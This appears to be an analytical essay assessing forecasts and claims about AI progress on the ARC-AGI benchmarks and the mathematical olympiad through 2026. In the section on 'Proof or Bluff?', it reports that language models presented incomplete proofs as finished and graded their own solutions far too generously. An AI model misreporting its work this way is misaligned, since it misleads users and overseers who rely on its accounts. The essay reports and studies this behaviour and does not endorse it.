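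Critics often say that Chollet promised to call any system that passed the test AGI, and then went back on it. He wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that the test "is not an acid test for AGI" and that he and his colleagues had repeated this dozens of times that year. This is his own account, written after a model had done well, so it can't by itself establish what he said beforehand. But the accusation is also unproven, because it needs a dated sentence in which he made the promise, and the name of a contest isn't one. A fairer complaint is that the organizers picked a name that invited the misunderstanding and, by Chollet's account, spent the year correcting it.

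### The o3 result of 20 December 2024

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize had tested it on 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which ARC Prize does not publish but sends to companies when it tests their models. o3 scored 75.7% when it generated six answers per puzzle and 87.5% when it generated 1,024. The higher score was slightly above the estimate for an average person. As Mitchell understood the procedure, the system submitted whichever answer came up most often.

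Chollet conceded that the result was a genuine breakthrough and that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," he wrote. In the same report, he said he didn't think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

These two statements are compatible. Suppose someone had given o3 a 10% chance of scoring this well and a 1% chance of being AGI, and assumed that any AGI would score this well. The result would surprise them and raise their estimate that o3 is AGI from 1% to 10%, but that would still leave a 90% chance that it is not.

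Chollet was less willing to give up his theory of language models. He suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning while a second model judges which ones look promising, much as AlphaZero searches through chess moves. If so, o3 was close to the approach he had earlier called the best path to AGI, in which a neural network guides a search for programs, and its success supported his view. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought the comparison with AlphaZero was misguided and that o3 could be a single language model writing out its answer. That would mean a language model had done something Chollet thought was beyond them.

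Chollet's explanation was convenient for him, and it resembles a forecaster's defense that the conditions of the forecast did not hold. But he admitted that outsiders could only speculate about how o3 worked. He also listed two ways o3 departed from what he had recommended. It reasoned in ordinary language instead of code that a computer can run and check, and it depended on examples of reasoning that human experts had labeled.

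### Objections to the o3 score

OpenAI had trained o3 on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles. Marcus objected in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread* that a person takes the test after seeing only a few sample items, and that viewers of OpenAI's announcement could easily have thought o3 had done the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had added to the confusion by saying that the company had not "targeted" the test. Marcus wanted to see how the same model scored without training on the puzzles. Chollet agreed that this would have been the best comparison, and ARC Prize said it had not yet run that comparison.

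Defenders replied that people are supposed to train on a public training set, and that nobody had complained when earlier contestants did so. But Mitchell was disappointed that the best programs in the 2024 contest, which reached about 55%, relied on heavy training with extra puzzles made from the originals. So her objection to o3 passes the symmetry test. It also discounts o3's result by a reasonable amount, because systems built specifically for ARC had trained on the same public puzzles and still scored 20 points lower than o3 did with six samples.

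Marcus went further and called what OpenAI had shown "disappointing". That is hard to reconcile with a rise from 5% to 75.7% in a year, even if the training accounts for much of it. He accepted that the testing was legitimate under the rules, and he was right in his main complaint, which was about the impression OpenAI had given.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to the amount of computation. He calculated that in the 1,024-sample run, o3 wrote about 137 pages per attempt and 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. His ten-year-old child, he noted, could do such puzzles in about four minutes. He put the cost at about $30,000 per puzzle.

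The cost figures changed twice. At the time of the announcement, Mitchell gave $20 per puzzle for the six-sample run and an estimate of several thousand dollars for the larger one. In March 2025 ARC Prize recalculated both using the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model. In December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens (words or pieces of words), which gives about $27 and $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize seems to have missed one line of its table in the second correction, and that line works out to about $600 per million tokens. At that price the larger run would have cost about $34,000 per puzzle, which is probably where Ord's figure comes from. The six-sample run would have cost about $20,000 in total at the same price, twice the $10,000 limit of the leaderboard on which ARC Prize had ranked it first. ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

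Ord's standard predates o3, since efficiency had been part of Chollet's definition of intelligence since 2019. But even with 1,024 samples, o3 had to settle on an answer without knowing which of its attempts were correct, so a model that rarely found the rule would not have gained much from voting. Most of the score also didn't depend on the larger run. Six samples gave 75.7%, and 170 times as much computation added only 12 points. Even the smaller run produced about 250,000 words per puzzle, so Ord's objection does count against the idea that o3 reasoned as efficiently as a child, though much less against the claim that it could solve unfamiliar puzzles.

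Mitchell had made a similar complaint on social media, writing that "brute-force compute" defeated the purpose of the test. In her longer post she kept the objection but withdrew the phrase, saying that "heuristic search" was closer because the model generates its attempts intelligently.

Marcus also complained about the graphs that OpenAI and Chollet published, which left out other groups' results, including one from an MIT laboratory that fell about halfway between o3 and its predecessor, o1. The omission made o3's advance over the rest of the field look larger than it was. Chollet's own text supports this, since he mentions that a large ensemble of contest entries that used little compute could score 81% on the private puzzles. These results make o3's score less exceptional, but people had built the contest entries for ARC, while o3 was a general model that also did well on difficult mathematics.

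Marcus agreed with the psychologist Brenden Lake that nobody should have called the test ARC-AGI, because passing it was at most necessary for AGI, not sufficient. Chollet did not really disagree. The objection mattered more for enthusiasts. Mitchell saw many people on social media predicting that such systems would soon beat humans at most reasoning tasks, and the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose joked that OpenAI would of course announce AGI on the day his vacation started.

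### The o3 that OpenAI released

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and confirmed that it was not the version ARC Prize had tested. The released model scored 41% on the original puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it often failed to return any answer, so ARC Prize left those runs off its leaderboard. People who had expected the released model to match the tested version's 87.5% were wrong by more than 30 points.

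Part of the drop may be due to a lack of practice, as Marcus suspected, but the two versions could also have differed in other ways, such as how long they reasoned. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much each difference contributed.

The economist Tyler Cowen nevertheless said that the released o3 was AGI. A day later he said he didn't mind if other people preferred not to call it that. Cowen may have meant something less demanding than Chollet's definition, but his claim is difficult to test if he doesn't mind others rejecting it. The model did very badly on ARC Prize's next set of puzzles.

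### ARC-AGI-2 and Chollet's forecast

In December 2024, Chollet said early data suggested that ARC-AGI-2, a harder test in the same format, might reduce o3's score to under 30% even with heavy computation, while a smart person would still score over 95% without training. ARC Prize launched the test in March 2025. The released version of o3 scored about 3%, and people averaged 60%.

The part about o3 came true by a wide margin, although the model tested was a different version and used less computation. The part about people is harder to judge. The average person's score of 60% is far below 95%, but it does not refute his prediction, which was about a "smart human". ARC Prize calls the puzzles solvable for people because at least two of its testers solved each one within two attempts, which is a much weaker standard than requiring most people to solve most puzzles.

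The forecast also had an unusual advantage, because Chollet was helping to design the test it was about. Anyone can make a test that a model fails by making it hard enough, so such a forecast is meaningful only if it also requires that people find the test easy. People found this one harder than he had predicted.

The prize rules changed as well. In December 2024 ARC Prize had committed to keeping the grand prize open until someone produced an efficient, open-source program that scored 85%. It then applied the 85% threshold to ARC-AGI-2. This made the prize much harder to win, because an ensemble of entries had already reached 81% on the old puzzles. But ARC Prize made the change openly. It had announced the new test in the same report in which it praised o3, and Chollet wrote there that the test had been in development since 2022.

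The new test remained difficult for about a year. In November 2025 the best contest entry scored 24%, and ARC Prize reported that the grand prize was still unclaimed. By March 2026 The Decoder was describing both sets of puzzles as effectively saturated, largely because of the software that developers had built around the models. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. Ten entries share the top score of 98.5% on the original puzzles.

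The contest had a similar outcome. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the results of 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, using a system that ran offline. This weakens the objection about computation, at least for this kind of puzzle, because contestants must work within fixed limits and can't use a large company's servers.

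### Whether the models find the intended rules

Mitchell thought the most pressing question about o3 was whether it had found the rules the task designers had in mind, since a correct grid does not prove that it had. She compared o3 with a neural network that DeepMind had trained to play Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The network scored very well, but its performance collapsed when other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned which patterns of pixels went with which moves, without learning the concept of a paddle or a ball.

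If she is right that the systems rely on such shortcuts, they should do worse on variations of puzzles they have solved, on new puzzles about the same concepts, and on the same concepts outside colored grids. Her group had already built a benchmark called ConceptARC to test systems on new puzzles about the same concept. She also wanted to know whether the systems could explain their answers in terms of the right concepts.

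She would have expected the released o3's fall from 53% to 3% between the two sets of puzzles, but it is weak evidence for shortcuts because people found the new puzzles harder too. The 2026 scores are evidence against narrow shortcuts. Models now solve more than nine in ten ARC-AGI-2 puzzles they have not seen, which would be unlikely if they relied on shortcuts that break when a paddle moves. They could still be getting the right grid from a rule the designer never intended, and accuracy alone can't rule that out.

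### ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over memory

ARC Prize had begun work on a third test before the end of 2024, and launched it in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a system has to explore to discover the goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and a list of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people playing for the first time. To get 100%, it must complete every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

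When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.51%, and the test's creators took this as a sign of how far AI was from human adaptability. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in May. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month.

OpenAI then blamed the test in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It explained that ARC Prize's harness, the software that connects a model to the games, threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, a technique called compaction.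 On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI's criticism of the test implied that a model would do much better if it could remember its own thinking. Anyone could check this, and a model did do much better, with settings that OpenAI already used in its products. The criticism still looks like an enthusiast's excuse for an embarrassing score, since OpenAI probably would not have examined a flattering one so closely. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they were available to all customers, had not been developed for the test, and were reported along with the cost.

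Zeng and colleagues got even better results from existing models by having them write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and plan with it. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this method scored 99% on the public games without any change to the models. The scores below 1% in the spring had therefore measured the model and harness together. Anyone who cited them as a measure of the models alone, including the people who ran the test, overstated what they showed.

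In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness and with a "provider adapter" that preserves the model's reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its best scores as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Memory mattered more than extra reasoning, since Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", far above its best result without the adapter. In one set of runs with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

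There is still a good argument for the standard harness. It lets a model write notes for itself, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way, by deciding what is worth writing down. But human players kept their train of thought between moves, so the adapter gives the closer comparison with people. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. In the latest results Faisal reports, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard conditions with 81.2%.

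### How the two sides took the ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. After Astra's result, it reported that this hypothesis had failed for the leading models. In February 2026 Chollet expected models to saturate the new test in "about one year", and faster if the big laboratories aimed at it directly, according to a post quoted by commenters replying to intenex on Hacker News. Astra did it in about seven months. Chollet then said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his forecast for AGI closer, as Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports. He did not attribute the speed to OpenAI aiming at the test, although his forecast had allowed for that explanation.

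He did not call Astra AGI, and neither did ARC Prize, which said it had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did call it AGI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". That score is correct for one of the two conditions, but it can't support Brockman's claim alone. Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard conditions, but Pixel Magazine notes that both models scored 61 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of knowledge, coding and reading.

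In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called Astra's success impressive but not proof of AGI, "despite the name of the task". He had already made that point about the name in 2024. He also found the result "extraordinarily" vindicating, because he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and Astra had kept track of the games in its own compact symbolic notation.

ARC Prize's examples support the description. In one game, Astra's notes recorded the lengths of several moving parts and which control changed each of them. The examples are also the most direct evidence available on Mitchell's question, since they show a model writing down the mechanics of a game and not just a list of winning moves. But Marcus would have claimed support from a failure too. He would have taken a poor score as confirmation that language models can't build models of the world, and he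 took a good one as proof that they need symbols to do it. An enthusiast for scale could reply that nobody had to add the symbols by hand, because the trained model came up with them. For the result to vindicate him, Marcus would have to say what kind of success would have counted as evidence against his view.

He did make one prediction that could be proved wrong. He suspected that Astra would have "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world and do best on tasks whose answers a computer can check. He gave no number, just as he had given none in his forecast about GPT-4.

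### Chollet's rule for recognizing AGI

In his report on o3, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. This could be a fixed standard, since the wording stays the same while the tests change, but it could also let him put off saying whether AGI has arrived indefinitely, because there is always another test to try.

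| Test | Launch | Ordinary people | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 85% | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (o3 preview, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 60% | 3% (released o3, April 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 48%, by OpenAI's estimate for the public games | 0.51% (best model at launch) | 100% with adapter (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |

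So far the rule has worked better than its critics might expect. Each time Chollet said that AGI had not arrived, his organization produced a new test on which ordinary people did far better than the best models. Someone who was merely making excuses could not have kept producing such tests. Anyone who applies the rule is also predicting that the next test will show a gap, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

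The rule's weak point is that it doesn't define "easy". Human scores in the table fall from one test to the next, though they aren't strictly comparable, because the estimate for the first test came partly from its easier puzzles and the third test scores efficiency as well as success. If designers may call a task easy when an average person gets 60%, or when two testers solve it, they can keep finding gaps between humans and AI for longer than the plain meaning of the rule allows. The rule also doesn't specify who has to look for a new task, how long they have to look, or which harness the model may use. Chollet could settle most of these questions by stating in advance what share of ordinary people must succeed and under what conditions models will take the test.

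The time each new test lasts has also been shrinking toward zero. The first lasted five years, the second about one, and the third less than six months if the adapter counts. Chollet's rule treats AGI as a point that the world either has or hasn't reached, but people can measure how long the tests last along the way.

ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says the organization plans to launch in early 2027, will make the December 2024 rule even harder to apply. It is meant to test invention, the creation of new ideas rather than the use of known ones, and ARC Prize had said in September that it was looking at ways to evaluate "open-ended innovation". Most people do not find it easy to come up with an idea nobody has had before. If ordinary people can do the new tasks, the rule stands and the models face another fair test. But a model's failure on tasks that are also hard for ordinary people would not show,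 under that rule, that AGI is still missing, and anyone who said it did would be changing the standard.

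## Gold-medal scores at the 2025 mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is hard even for the talented school students who enter it, whereas Chollet designed his puzzles to be easy for people. Contestants get nine hours over two days to solve six problems with pen and paper. Experts mark each solution out of seven, and a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point. Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold.

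In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score. In the months before, several people had written down what they expected and what such a result would mean, so their reactions are easier to check than most.

### Expectations before July 2025

In 2022 few forecasters expected this so soon. Between June and October of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave the gold-level result that came in July 2025 a 2.3% chance, and experts gave it 8.6%. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a public disagreement with Yudkowsky, had put it below 8%. The tournament's participants overestimated progress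 in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology.

By the summer of 2025, a gold medal for an AI system was no longer unlikely. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together scored 28 points, one short of gold that year. But these were specialized systems. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the systems took two to three days. It was much less clear whether a general language model could read the problems in English and write proofs in the time students get.

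The best evidence suggested that AI could not reach a gold-medal score. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave leading models the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad within hours of their release, before any model could have trained on them. Each model tried each problem four times. Two judges marked each solution, and every judge had been on a national IMO team or in the final stage of selection for one. The six models in the original March version all scored below 5%. A later version added five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%, and a May update of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 30% but came out after the problems were public.

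The models almost always presented their proofs as finished, but they often dismissed a crucial step as "trivial" or generalized from a few small cases without proof. When Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini and Claude 3.7 grade the solutions, both gave far too many points, in some cases about 20 times as many as the human judges. The team concluded that language models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning" and that existing training methods might not be enough.

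Davis and Marcus called the scores dismal in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, published that April. But they put more weight on the false claims of success than on the low scores. They wrote that the really important challenge was to get the models to say "I give up" when they could not solve a problem. They also discussed a reply from the economist Kevin Bryan, who thought better prompts would help. Davis and Marcus granted that this was sometimes true and said anyone who believed it should produce the evidence.

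### The scores and who marked them

Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold cutoff for 2025. Both received full marks on problems 1 to 5 and no points on problem 6.

OpenAI had not entered the contest. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI tried its model on the problems after seeing how well the model did on related tasks, and that OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced the score on 19 July. GDN Online notes that three former IMO medalists from outside the company graded the solutions, and Wei said all three had to agree on each mark.

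By arrangement with Google DeepMind, IMO coordinators marked its model's proofs by the same criteria as the students'. DeepMind announced the score on 21 July. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a model that explored several lines of reasoning in parallel and wrote its proofs in English within the time limit. DeepMind had given it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and general tips on approaching the IMO. The organizers confirmed that the answers were correct and complete, but they did not check the system that produced them.

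Publicly available models did much worse on the same six problems. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, reports that all of these models scored below 40%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average of 13 points.

### Greg Burnham's forecast

In a forecast published before the contest, Epoch AI researcher Greg Burnham set out how he would interpret different results and called medals "a fickle metric" (Epoch AI, 2025). The score needed for gold depends on how hard the problems are for students, and different things are hard for machines. A score of 30, for example, would have won gold in 2024 but not in 2025.

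Burnham was looking for creative solutions. AlphaProof had solved a very hard problem in 2024 through a long analysis of cases that no mathematician would want to read, and he thought this sort of grinding would not work in most interesting mathematics. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold in 2025, nearly all of that from the chance that it would grind out solutions. He gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver, but only a 5% chance that one would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest of each day. If language models solved either of those problems, he wrote, it would "at a minimum, represent a leap forward in their proof-writing capabilities", because the proofs would be long.

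Both models solved problem 3, so the 5% event happened. Solving five of the six problems requires solving 3 or 6, so Burnham could not consistently have given a language model more than a 5% chance of solving five. A common scoring method squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened. This gives Burnham 0.95² = 0.90, where 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a 50% forecast gets 0.25. That is a bad miss, but even a good forecaster should see a 5% event happen one time in twenty. His 60% forecast came true comfortably. The 70% forecast can't be scored because Google announced no AlphaProof result, though the startup Harmonic solved five problems with another system that writes formal proofs.

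Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Burnham posted that he was pretty happy with how his predictions were holding up, but that language models had improved at proofs sooner than he had expected. By 7 August he had looked at the solutions, and in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) he argued that the result was only incremental progress. He relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who had rated problem 3 at 25 and problem 6 at 50, which he called "brutal".

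| Problem | Chen's rating | Burnham's view of the problem | Burnham's view of the AI solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | One insight cracks it | Reached the insight through a lot of algebra |
| 2 | 20 | A total grind | Ground through it |
| 3 | 25 | Doing the obvious thing works | Took the usual human route |
| 4 | 15 | Straightforward, with many cases | Took the usual human route |
| 5 | 15 | Doing the obvious thing works | Took the usual human route |
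| 6 | 50 | Needs creativity and abstraction | No correct answer |

Five of the 2025 problems were rated 25 or lower for difficulty, which had happened in only one other contest since 2000. Google had announced in May that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad, and the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. Burnham therefore thought that the five easier problems required nothing new from AI systems and that the sixth was too hard to be informative.

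### How Burnham's reading does on the four tests

Burnham had set out most of this interpretation before the contest. He had said that people would need to look at the particular problems, used difficulty ratings, and named creativity as the thing to look for. The students' results also support Chen's low difficulty rating for problem 3. More than 15% of them solved it, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years.

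But he had not made an exception for an easy problem 3. He had said that solving it would be at least a leap in proof-writing, yet in August he called the same achievement incremental, without mentioning that earlier statement or the 5%. On this one point he changed his standard after the result, although his July post had partly admitted it. He had a good reason for the change, and could have said that he had expected problem 3 to be hard and in 2025 it wasn't.

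Burnham was evenhanded about strong and weak results. Anyone who wanted to play down the result could have cited the models' failure on problem 6, but he wrote that it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. In his forecast, he had also allowed that a poor score might just mean the problems were unusually hard for AI.

His argument about proportion works for creativity but goes too far on proof-writing. He granted that both models had solved five problems with one submission each and without a logical gap, and he called this a real accomplishment in reliability. But reliability is a large part of the ability that a proof contest measures. If the five attempts are independent, a model with a 40% chance of writing a complete proof for each problem will solve all five about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), while a model with a 90% chance on each will do so 59% of the time. Forty percent is a generous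 figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which earned 13 of the 35 points available on those problems (37%), including partial credit. A perfect score on five medium problems is therefore strong evidence of a large improvement over the public models, even if none of the problems was especially hard.

Burnham answered that the improvement had come earlier. He wrote that he had seen in March that models such as o3-mini had much of the raw material for the US problems, and that small improvements would probably be enough. Deep Think's result in May supported this. Davis and Marcus reported in the *Plot Twist* they added to their analysis that Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had used a multi-step procedure to get Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same five IMO problems, though two of the solutions needed hints about the particular problem. This is also some evidence for Bryan's view that prompting mattered.

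The best model available at the time of the US olympiad in March scored about 25% on it, and the best models scored 83% on the IMO in July. The July result can fairly be called a small advance on the May one, but readers who are told at every step that the latest advance is incremental may never notice the total gain.

If Burnham was right that the models could only do medium problems, they should also fail on harder ones that need a new idea. He tried the public version of Deep Think six times on a 2024 problem that Chen had rated 35, and it failed every time, though this was not the version that had won gold. In his October report on Deep Think, listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page, he still found "limited creativity". His only estimate of when this might change was in July, when he wrote that a creative solution or a solved problem 3 or 6 might come "next year".

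### Tao's conditions

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician and former IMO gold medalist, objected to the way such results were reported. On Mastodon, he asked readers to imagine an olympiad team whose leader gives the students several days per problem, rewrites the questions, and lets them use reference books and software. The leader also has all six students work together, steers them away from dead ends, and submits only their best solution. If the team does badly, the leader might withdraw it without telling anyone. Tao argued that students who would struggle to win bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these conditions. He said he would not comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance.

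His rule passes the symmetry test because it applies to good and bad scores alike, and he said it wasn't about any single result. The rule also makes the OpenAI announcement easier to assess. Wei said in the announcement that the model had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the students, read the official questions and used no tools or internet, although Davis and Marcus later wrote that OpenAI had not said whether it kept to the students' conditions. The objection about silent withdrawal is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI decided to run the test after promising results elsewhere and, not having entered the contest, could have withheld a bad score. DeepMind's model also kept to the time limit, but it reasoned in parallel and received general tips.

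These differences matter for ranking the two models or comparing either with the students, but they matter much less to whether a language model can write such proofs at all. Most people could not solve five IMO problems even with extra time, teamwork and general advice.

The mathematician Emily Riehl made a related objection in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. Models often use a "best-of-n" strategy, in which they write several solutions, grade them and submit the strongest. She compared this to several students working separately and then choosing one solution to hand in. That is a fair reason not to rank the models alongside the students. But the strategy works only if the model can tell good proofs from bad ones without seeing the official marks, and Petrov and colleagues had found in the spring that models were bad at this. MathArena also let the public models choose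 the best of 32 attempts, and they still scored below 40%.

Nobody outside the companies knew how much computation the results had taken. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organization could not validate the amount used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. An enormous computing bill would have been a good reason to doubt that the models would soon be useful, but not that the proofs were correct. Burnham had taken this position before the contest, when he argued that AlphaProof's several days of computing in 2024 were unimportant because engineers can usually speed up a system once it works.

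### Davis and Marcus, and the distance to research

In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold* (2025), Davis and Marcus called the performance "awfully impressive" and said there had clearly been significant progress. Davis had once placed sixth in the US olympiad, and the two paid closer attention to the proofs than most commentators did. OpenAI's model answered problem 2, a geometry question, with more than 300 lines of algebra, while DeepMind's Deep Think gave the sort of geometric argument that the problem's setters probably had in mind. Burnham doesn't mention this point in DeepMind's favor in his August article, although he had written beforehand that he would be interested to see more humanlike geometry from a language model and mostly didn't expect it.

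Davis and Marcus also kept to the standard they had set in April. One of their open questions was whether the systems had given up on problem 6 or invented a nonsensical answer. Wei replied for OpenAI that the model knew it did not have a correct solution, and it submitted none. They had asked for this behavior, but one example from one unreleased model is only weak evidence that the wider problem was solved.

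Their doubts about whether the methods would carry over to other problems were reasonable, since neither company had explained why its model did so much better than earlier ones. They noticed that OpenAI's proofs read like the muttering of an unpracticed speaker, and suspected that the model was not a standard language model. If the ability depended on a special model built for olympiads, ordinary models should not have acquired it soon afterward. But early in 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told Burnham and a colleague, in an interview published by Epoch AI, that basically every frontier model had reached gold on the last IMO. This does not settle how well the methods work outside mathematics.

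Davis and Marcus argued less convincingly about research. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had predicted world-class AI mathematicians within a year, and they called this "pure fantasy". They pointed out that AI had proved only one theorem of middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture in 1996. That record justifies doubt about a one-year deadline, but not the near certainty that "fantasy" implies.

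Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, expressed the same doubt with more care. He recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he could not have helped the research mathematicians there. He called it an open question whether machines would progress from school techniques to modern research. His comparison is accurate about the models of July 2025, but it is little guide to how long the gap would last, because Buzzard himself went on to become a research mathematician. Riehl instead set a condition, saying she would accept AI's help only with proofs that a computer could formally check, and wrote that "we aren't quite there, yet". The Riemann proof of November 2026 was written in Lean, so a computer can check it this way.

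### Claims on the enthusiasts' side

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the result might end up looking like a "moon-landing moment" for AI. Davis and Marcus called this "preposterous" and replied that the models were in a 45-way tie for 27th place in a contest for high school students. Their objection is partly unfair, because a rank among the world's best students is a poor measure of how surprising it is that a machine is among them at all. But Bubeck's comparison was overstated, because it rested on one exam that the model's own maker had administered. It also couldn't be proved wrong, since he gave no date and no way to tell whether the moment had come.

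In the same post he said that a machine that predicts the next word had produced "genuinely creative proofs". This claim was more specific, and anyone could check it because OpenAI had published the solutions. Burnham checked them and found that three took the standard human route, while the solution to problem 1 used a lot of algebra and the solution to problem 2 relied on laborious, routine work. A proof that follows the obvious path is a poor example of creativity, even though creativity is hard to define. Wei similarly overstated the result when he said that the model could craft arguments "at the level of human mathematicians", since the contest is for people who haven't yet started university.

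Elon Musk exaggerated in the opposite direction. He called the result a notable milestone but "already borderline trivial for AI", although his own company's Grok 4 had scored about 12% on the same problems. He probably would not have called the score trivial if Grok had achieved it, in which case his remark fails the symmetry test.

OpenAI's team did better when it made predictions. Sheryl Hsu, who worked on the model, wrote that she wouldn't be surprised if models were deriving new theorems and contributing to original research by the following year. Her wording was cautious, but she gave a date for something that had not yet happened, and it did happen in 2026. Wei also acknowledged that an earlier forecast of his had been too low. In 2021 his doctoral adviser asked him to forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. He predicted a score of 30% on MATH, a set of competition questions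 much easier than the IMO's, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

The press also played down the result. An Agence France-Presse report carried by Dawn opened by saying that humans had beaten the AI models, because five students had perfect scores. That was true, though the models had outscored the great majority of the 630 contestants. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* at least set a perfect score as the next standard in advance, saying it was still to come.

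### What happened in 2026

Models passed that standard at the next contest. The first sign came in March, when MathArena repeated its test on the new US olympiad. GPT-5.4 scored 95%, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), up from a best score of under 5% in the original *Proof or Bluff?* a year earlier. AI graders had been far too generous in 2025. This time MathArena used a panel of three AI models to grade the answers, to reduce the tendency of models to favor their own work.

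In July the IMO took place in Shanghai. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, scored 42 out of 42 and was the lightest model in its family. Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 students had perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Companies received the problems after the students had finished, had to submit within a time limit and could not intervene. Xiaohongshu said that the IMO's organizers marked the solutions. These rules address several of Tao's concerns, but not how much computation the models used or whether they worked in parallel.

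The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other models and reported that all of them scored 42. The cost had also fallen sharply. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a test in which the coding company ran eight models and had their proofs graded blind. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, scored 30 points for 12 cents, while Claude Fable 5's run cost about 140 times as much. The gold cutoff in 2026 was 29, so 30 points was enough for gold, though it would have been five points short in 2025. This again supports Burnham's point about medals. The perfect scores don't have this weakness, because a model that solves every problem has solved the hardest one too. Burnham had given that kind of success a 5% chance the year before.

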